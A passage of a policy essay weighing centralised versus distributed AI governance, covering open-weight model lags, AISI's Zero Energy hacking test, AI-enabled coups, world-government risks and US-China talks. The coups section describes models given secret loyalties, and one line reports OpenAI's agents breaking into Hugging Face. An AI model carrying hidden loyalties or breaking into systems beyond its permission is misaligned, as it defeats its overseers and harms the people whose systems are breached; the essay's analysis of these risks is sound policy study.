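Open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months in general ability. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its capability index was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

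Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

Open-weight models seem to lag closed ones by slightly longer in hacking than they do on average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months and found that it was shrinking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed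 models had reached six or seven months earlier.

These figures compare released models. Developers often have stronger unreleased models, so they could warn software makers and governments earlier if they shared what they knew. Even so, half a year is very little time for a hospital or a water company to replace old equipment.

### The autumn cyberattacks

Attackers are already using cheap models. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine open-weight models, or models accessed through illegal resellers, with software originally written to test network defences. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups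 use it.

The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. According to Martin, the tools search faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but they are noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency cautions that later tools may be harder to detect.

Much worse news came a week later. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

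AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April a model was the first to complete an easier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results, but users of an open-weight model can switch them off themselves. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, anyone could download a comparable model by about June 2027.

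The NCSC's reassurance therefore applies to the attacks of autumn 2026, most of which exploited neglect of basic security. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the agency recommends, but the model still got in. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

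Central control over AGI would not have stopped the autumn attacks, because the attackers used models that were already in circulation. At most, it could keep stronger models from entering circulation, and only if it also stopped Chinese and American companies from publishing weights.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin's alternative to stopping AI is *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He prefers defences that many people can use without relying on a central authority, because when defence is easy, nobody has a strong reason to seize control. Bostrom supports a similar principle, *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones so that the protection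 comes first if possible.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can keep capable models in a few hands for long. They think trying would make society fragile, because it would depend on a few guarded systems. They would put defences where attacks arrive. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Earlier bug-finding tools also ended up helping defenders, who could search their own code before attackers did.

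Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and high-risk uses need testing. This would give people time to notice if they were losing control of important decisions. Their forecast is about how quickly people put AI to use, so rapid progress in the models since 2025 does not refute it.

Slow adoption hurts security, however. A hospital has to test a change before it affects patient records, while a criminal can try a new tool immediately. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders can do much with AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. A defensive agent that makes a mistake might shut down the system it protects, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short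 term, according to Martin.

### Whether defences would come in time

Bostrom argues that if we wait for a clear threat, the warning may come too late. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining, within days, how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system takes years to build, and treaties often take decades. The nuclear powers have known since the Cold War that their arsenals could destroy them, but they still haven't given up the weapons. Faster work on defences would not solve the problem if attack kept its advantage no matter how far technology advanced.

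The argument that attackers have an advantage over defenders is much more convincing for biology than for computers. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. The victims of a computer attack also usually survive and can learn from it. The events of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the worst case, in which one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

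Buterin accepts that defences might not be ready. As a fallback, he suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) hardware controls that could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Someone would have to operate these controls, so even a decentralised defence might need a central authority in an emergency.

The case for many developers would look stronger if an open-weight model solved Zero Energy in 2027 and serious breaches still fell among organisations that followed current security advice. It would also look stronger if routine screening of DNA orders and early detection of outbreaks were in place before open-weight models could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Central control would look more necessary if attackers kept breaking into well-run networks after defenders had adopted the same models, or if investigators found that an open-weight model had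 supplied expertise the attackers lacked in even one attempted biological attack.

The useful evidence on gradual disempowerment is what happens when people try to take decisions back from AI. If a bank or ministry could restore human approval after a serious AI error and keep operating, human control would still be possible under competition. Critch's account would be coming true if institutions regularly lost customers or fell behind rivals after restoring human approval, and governments declined to require it of everyone for fear of foreign competition.

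## Would a single authority abuse its power?

A single authority could stop dangerous model weights from spreading and make every company restore human approval of important decisions. But the people who ran it, or a government that took it over, could use AI against everyone else. In the worst case, whoever built AGI first would rule the world.

### From AGI project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AI project's governing board could gain overwhelming power without anyone planning it. Developers have to decide whom their AI obeys, including when its written principles are unclear or somebody wants to change them, and the board is the obvious choice. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build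 an army very fast, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their attempts to catch up. The board could give some of this power away, for instance by publishing the AI's weights, but nobody could force it to.

The argument works only if developers can align AGI, since a misaligned system might not obey the board. The intelligence explosion must also be fast, last long enough to create an enormous lead, and happen mostly inside the project, without chips or services that outsiders could withhold. The argument also fails if someone stops the project in time. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" but gives no probability for one that meets all these conditions. It says only that present evidence cannot rule one out, and it accepts that competitors might soon catch up instead.

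A private company is the least likely to get this far. Its government has an army, can watch the company, and can seize it or threaten to. A national project has no government above it, though foreign governments might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the weights.

### Why Forethought still prefers governments

Despite this, Forethought thinks the danger of an accidental world government is a reason to prefer a public project. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A privately built AGI might obey the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. Even if it obeyed the company's formal rules, the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. If that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would rule. Democracies at least have experience of restraining leaders. Forethought also expects the government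 to step in eventually, and thinks a project planned in advance would be better than one set up in haste without foreign partners.

Most of these reasons concern how the project would behave once it ruled. They don't show that a public project is safer overall, because the government is the body best able to stop a company, and that check is lost if the government runs the project itself. The US government switched off Anthropic's best models in one evening in June 2026, and no institution could do the same to the US government. A footnote in the reposted version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* concedes that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do, and that favouring a government project might therefore make extreme concentration of power more likely.

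The case for several governments instead of one is stronger. The same footnotes contain a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. The chance of an attempt to make the project autocratic is then 20% if one leader controls it, and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders would have to conspire. The risk accumulates as leaders change. Over five successive leaders, the chance that at least one has authoritarian impulses is 67% in a single country, while the chance that all four coalition leaders have them at once is still below 1%.

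That calculation treats the leaders as independent, but a war or an economic collapse could push several democracies in the same direction. It also assumes that four governments have to agree. MacAskill's draft treaty could let the United States make major decisions alone, which would return the risk to 20% however many partners had signed.

Forethought would restrict the coalition to democracies rather than give every person in the world a vote. Its first reason is that a worldwide vote would require the United States to give up so much power that it might prefer to go ahead alone.

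The second reason is that replacing one dictator with a government that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought cares about this number because more people hold a wider range of moral views, which makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, since a few hundred million people probably hold most of the moral views that 8 billion do. But it is a poor measure of fairness, because about nine in ten people would live outside the eight countries that Forethought thinks most likely to join.

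The third and most controversial reason is that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the eight likely members.

The numbers seem to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports on about 31,000 interviews. Pew's own headline figure is much lower, a median of 31% across all 24 countries. Forethought probably weighted the countries by population. India would dominate such an average because it has about two fifths of the people in the countries surveyed, and 85% of respondents there approved of at least one of the two systems.

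Weighting by population makes sense for a world in which every person has one vote. But approving of a strong leader in a survey is weak evidence that someone would give up elections to get one. When Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, the share of people who proposed replacing it reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. The survey on strong leaders is also not very reassuring about the coalition, since almost a third of its own citizens approved of one.

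Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes in advance. After AGI, a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for them. The coup collapsed after three days. Officials can also resist by losing files, engineers by switching off a network, and clerks by talking to a journalist. If AI systems replaced soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler would no longer need these people's consent.

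*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that answer to him personally. Someone involved in building the systems might give them secret loyalties, so that an army's AI seemed to obey the law until the coup. Or a few people might have exclusive use of the best models, which would let them plan and act far more effectively than their opponents. The person seizing power could be a head of state, a company executive or a military officer.

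Proposed safeguards against abuse of power include training AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to strong AI. A single project would make the last two harder, because only it could use the best models and few outside experts would know enough to inspect them.

Several competing projects would protect better against an executive at one of them who wanted to seize power than against a head of state. The others would have similar models and a strong reason to resist the executive, but a head of state can buy from whichever company sets the fewest conditions. The Pentagon, for example, quickly turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused its terms.

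### Why a world dictatorship might last

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains why a worldwide dictatorship might last, even though past dictatorships eventually softened or fell. He finds that economic failure did not end totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of life. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, although millions of their subjects starved. Change came with successors, such as Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth.

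The successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by closing the borders, as North Korea did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

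Caplan thought better surveillance would not make such regimes last much longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to frighten everyone else. He worried more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose secret doubters, or drugs that kept a dictator alive indefinitely. AI might solve it more directly, because if a ruler left the army and the ministries to AI systems trained to pursue his aims, the beliefs of the next generation of leaders would matter much less.

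He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raise it to 25% if it falls to one. He offers these numbers as guesses, and they are most useful for showing how much of the danger he attributes to political unification. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he repeated his warning that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about a greater one.

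Supporters of world government answer that its absence is dangerous too. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the trouble would come if it later decayed with no free country left outside it. Ilya Somin, a law professor who cites Caplan on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is also worried, but he guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

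Caplan grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. Whether to accept even his 25% risk of lasting tyranny therefore depends on how likely a person thinks extinction is. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should accept that risk to prevent extinction, but someone who puts extinction at 10% and thinks the two outcomes equally bad should reject it.

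Caplan and Forethought also disagree about how a world government might come about. Caplan expects countries to merge gradually, as much of Europe has. Bostrom had suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, but Caplan found it "highly implausible" that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough. So far, open-weight models have trailed the leading models by only a few months, which supports Caplan's view. An intelligence explosion would test it, because a lead of a few months could then be worth as much as years of ordinary progress.

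### Forbidding AGI and building it

Caplan's warning may apply to the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They accept that a government could abuse its controls on chips and researchers, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They expect that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies and with very little public oversight. If the system were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and few mechanisms would stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give nobody that power and allow time to design institutions that could handle it.

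They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The new powers could be narrow and public, and several countries could share control of them.

The estimate of one to ten people fits the founders' voting power at Meta and Anthropic reasonably well. But several companies are close together at the frontier, so that few people would hold control only if one company pulled far ahead. Scher and colleagues' argument therefore depends on much the same conditions as Forethought's. If no developer gained a decisive advantage, present policy would be less dangerous than Scher and colleagues think, and the treaty's new police powers would be harder to justify.

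If those conditions hold, an authority that only forbids AGI is much safer than one that builds it. A corrupt official who took over the body that enforces a halt would have inspectors, a register of the world's chips and the power to close data centres. He could use these to ruin a company, favour one country or persecute researchers. Some people suspected the US government of punishing a critic when it acted against Anthropic. But the official would still need the member states' police and armies to enforce his orders, and any of them could refuse, while the head of a project that had built superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

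Caplan's 25% estimate does not apply to the treaty either, because almost 200 countries would still exist. They would be less independent, since its members could attack a country that broke the limits. But people could still compare one government with another, and an official who lost faith in his own could see that something better was possible.

| | Authority that only forbids AGI | Authority that builds AGI |
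|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Inspectors, records of chips, permission to train | AGI itself, its weights and the data centres that run it |
| Likely abuses | Favouritism, spying, retaliation against companies and researchers | All of these, and rule without the consent of soldiers or officials |
| Who must still obey its leaders | Police, armies and companies in the member states | Possibly nobody, once AI does their work |
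| How others could resist | Leave, refuse to enforce orders, or build AGI themselves | Act before the project gains a decisive lead |

An authority created to halt AI development could become one that builds AI. A halt gathers chips in known places, so a government could seize the data centres on its own territory and start a forbidden training run while its rivals were still complying. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, partly because a harsher treaty would be harder to agree. They also say that governments may want to reduce the danger of concentrated power before they lift the halt. If governments lifted it by starting a joint AGI project, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the dangers of an authority that builds AI would return.

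### Consent and secrecy

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI centralization and the One Ring* that a project could have no right to so much power even if it never mistreated anyone. If one organisation could take over the world, he argues, everyone else would live at its mercy, like a slave whose master happens to be kind. He considers it legitimate to gain influence by persuading people or selling them things they want, since they can say no. He prefers a large coalition of countries to a single company or country, but the coalition would still need its citizens' agreement, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing very quickly.

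Cotton-Barratt also argues that people behave well partly because they depend on others who have roughly as much power and can object. Someone with overwhelming power no longer feels that pressure, which is his explanation for why power corrupts. Cotton-Barratt allows that starting such a project might still be the best option available, but he wants the people who decide to recognise that they would be doing a kind of wrong.

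A halt also binds people who never agreed to it, but they would lose only permission to build one technology, while a project with a decisive advantage could take away their say over everything else. The objection about consent is at least as strong against a company that won the race, because hardly anyone outside it would have consented.

The public can't consent to a project if it doesn't know that the project exists or how far it has got. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that secrecy would increase both the risk of losing control of the AI and the concentration of power. He uses AGI to mean a system as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and thinks developers may well train one before 2030.

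Kokotajlo used to accept the usual defence of secrecy, that announcing progress would make rivals hurry. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks, which is a reason for some caution about openness. But if foreign intelligence services already know a project's capabilities, secrecy mainly keeps out legislators, judges and independent researchers, the people best placed to notice an abuse. A project could guard its weights closely and still publish the principles it trains into its models, its evidence that the models are safe, and the names of those who can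 give them orders. Publishing these would make it harder to train an AGI to serve one person without outsiders knowing.

### What specialists expect

Specialists in AI take the concentration of power seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They ranked power centralisation fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks, which included competitive dynamics (racing), each scored 3.49, so the order means little. When asked to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

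On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 11%. The estimate for racing fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert explained that the companies and states that develop AI are usually in the best position to benefit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself.

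If the experts are right, centralising AI to stop a race would reduce a danger that ordinary precautions can do a lot about and increase one that they can do less about. But the study supports that conclusion only modestly. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include the unfair distribution of benefits, so many of the experts may have had today's technology companies in mind rather than a government monopoly. Their definition of a catastrophe covered both a collapse of democracy and a financial loss of $100 billion. Each expert also had to imagine what the precautions would be.

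### Safeguards against a leader who wants to break them

Rules work well against leaders who are careless or fear being caught, but few would stop a leader who had decided to ignore the law and was willing to use force.

| Safeguard | How a leader might defeat it | When it could still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate that expires after a few years | Refuse to give up power | Other countries can still withhold chips or defend themselves |
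| Boards, courts and auditors | Dismiss them or ignore their decisions | The leader still needs staff and soldiers who respect them |
| AI trained to refuse illegal orders | Have engineers remove the training | No single person can change the model, and outsiders can test it |
| Split weights and kill switches | Seize the site while the model is running | Partners can act before the troops arrive |
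| Rival developers with similar models | Take them over or leave them far behind | The leader's advantage stays small |
| No AGI anywhere | Seize chips and build it secretly | Others discover the work before it is finished |

The mandate, the board and the courts all depend on people who can disobey. These checks would be fairly strong at first and get weaker with every job that AI took over. Governments could slow this by keeping people in a few essential posts, for example in the chain of command for weapons and in the control rooms of data centres. That would make the project less efficient, and in a race leaders would be under pressure to replace those people with AI.

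An AI that refused illegal orders could provide the same safeguard as a soldier who refuses to fire, and might be more reliable, since nobody could threaten its family. But in Forethought's argument, the governing board has the final say over the AI's principles, so a leader who controlled the board could change them. This safeguard would last only if several independent bodies had to approve every change and could check that the model in use was the one they had approved.

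Rival developers and a complete absence of AGI are the safeguards most likely to survive, because neither depends on the leader's cooperation, but a monopoly project rules out both. Rivals also bring back the dangers of racing and misuse, and halting AGI development requires inspectors who can find hidden chips. An international project would have to rely mainly on its members' ability to stop one another.

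The members could test that ability before anyone built AGI. They could hold a surprise drill in which the foreign partners had to shut down the main data centre while the host government tried to keep it running. If the host refused to take part or the shutdown failed, the partners could still withhold the next shipment of chips.

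## Would rival states accept a common authority?

Foreign partners could hold such a drill only after rival governments had agreed to share power over AI. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international body and eventually giving up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments are discussing much smaller steps on AI, and they give different accounts of their latest talks.

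### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study international control. The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee enlisted consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and finished its report in March. The report is named after Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written partly to draw lessons for AI, calls it the most detailed American proposal of the period.

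Oppenheimer's group thought inspections alone would fail. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with it. The group proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all uranium mines and refineries, and every plant that could help make a bomb. Any such plant run by a country would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Countries could still run civilian power stations on "denatured" fuel from the authority, which the group wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon.

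The authority in the 1946 plan would have spread its plants over several countries, so that no single country would inherit them all if the system collapsed. MacAskill's AGI project is less balanced, since half of its computers would be in the United States. But the 1946 plan was unbalanced in another way, because the United States would have handed over its facilities in stages and its bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making more bombs.

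### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he made several changes. Under his version, private companies would do much of the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

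He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States could then have learned what it most wanted to know and withdrawn, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

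On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, which at that point meant the United States would disarm. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood this as a veto.

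### Why the Soviet Union refused

Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But some Soviet objections would have troubled a more trusting government too. Inspectors who could find a hidden bomb plant could also show American bombers where it was. The United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, and a Soviet adviser predicted that the new authority would in practice be American.

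The United States was not much more committed. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan assumed it would last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By the middle of 1946, the administration had largely given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality in weapons or less conflict over Europe and Asia.

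Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto. Critics such as Acheson thought this pointless, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could threaten war whether or not anyone had vetoed a resolution. The halt treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give the United States and China a veto each. It therefore grants from the start the veto that Gromyko demanded, and by Acheson's reasoning it gives up little.

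### The weaker measures that followed

The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, provided they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian technology.

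By then the arms race that Oppenheimer's group had hoped to prevent was far advanced. The number of warheads had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The treaty has still been useful, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But the two superpowers agreed to put almost everyone else's nuclear industry under a common authority while keeping their own arsenals outside it. The equivalent for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier models and forbid other countries to build any. The two governments would accept that much more easily than a halt, but it would do nothing about the race between them.

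### How far the comparison holds

Any AI treaty would face the problem of stages again. Suppose the United States and China began by declaring all their advanced chips to each other. China would have to reveal its smuggled chips, whose number is very uncertain, while outsiders already know a good deal about American data centres. China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having each country track its own chips before it shows anyone the results.

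Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between early nuclear technology and AI, and most of them make agreement on AI harder.

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Accident risks that are subtle or depend on theory |
| How easily outsiders can watch | Weapons tests and a traceable supply of uranium | Less easily |
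| When more of it stops helping | Once a country can strike back after any attack | No obvious point |
| Relations between the rivals | Incompatible economic systems and little information | More trade, contact and information |

The last row favours agreement, and the balance of strength may too. The Soviet Union had no bomb to give up in 1946, whereas the United States and China both have advanced models and could each accept a limit on them. But the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it would have to give up more under equal limits.

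All this evidence comes from a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian who speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. Their general lessons seem more reliable. Fear of a technology can quickly turn an extreme proposal into official policy, as happened about ten months after Hiroshima. The coalition behind the proposal will include people with very different motives, some of them cynical, and their support may not last. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the backing of hard-headed nationalists may be essential, which counts against any AI treaty that appeals only to people who already favour world government.

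### Washington and Beijing in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans use Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

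Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but the channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might convince Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that they were still developing the channel in mid-November and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

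Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time accounts of what they agreed differed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no details of the guardrails.

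In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

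These accounts are compatible, but a government can easily deny a promise that only the other side has announced. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Without that explanation, even a general who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds could count as "involved". In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published an agreement between President Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

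The new American rule against renting chips to Chinese firms took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as its main protection will be reluctant to give it up for a treaty, much as American officials were reluctant to give up the atomic bomb.

### Paris, Bridgetown and the UN

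Other governments have been trying to agree without waiting for the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

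Two weeks later Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants also wanted frontier models kept under human control, and proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share.

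Countries without leading developers evidently want access to AI as well as protection from it. If a treaty froze today's positions, they might see it as another Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its sponsors would probably have to offer them something like the shared chips.

On 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for common minimum standards for frontier AI and common ways to check its risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and an international scientific panel. Neither has power over developers, and the United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution that would give the UN such power.

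| Initiative | Who agreed | What they agreed | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | To talk, and to set up a way to report incidents | A public definition of an incident |
| Human role in military AI | United States and China, by the American account | No major operation without a person involved | A written text |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing, and shared alerts | Deadlines, common risk limits and the two leading countries |
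| Bridgetown Call to Action | Participants in the summit | To urge more investment in poorer countries' AI | Obligations |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | A text and the consent of Washington and Beijing |

A commitment binds a government only if breaking it has consequences, because of a ratified treaty, a law that courts enforce, or partners who will withhold something valuable. None of these initiatives is binding in this sense. The rules that constrain AI companies in late 2026 are national, such as American chip controls and Chinese registration, or come from the European Union. The EU's 27 members have given the European Commission power to restrict or fine a model's provider, which shows that governments will sometimes accept a common authority over AI. But they already shared a market and a court, and none of them risked losing a lead in AI like America's.

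### One institution or several

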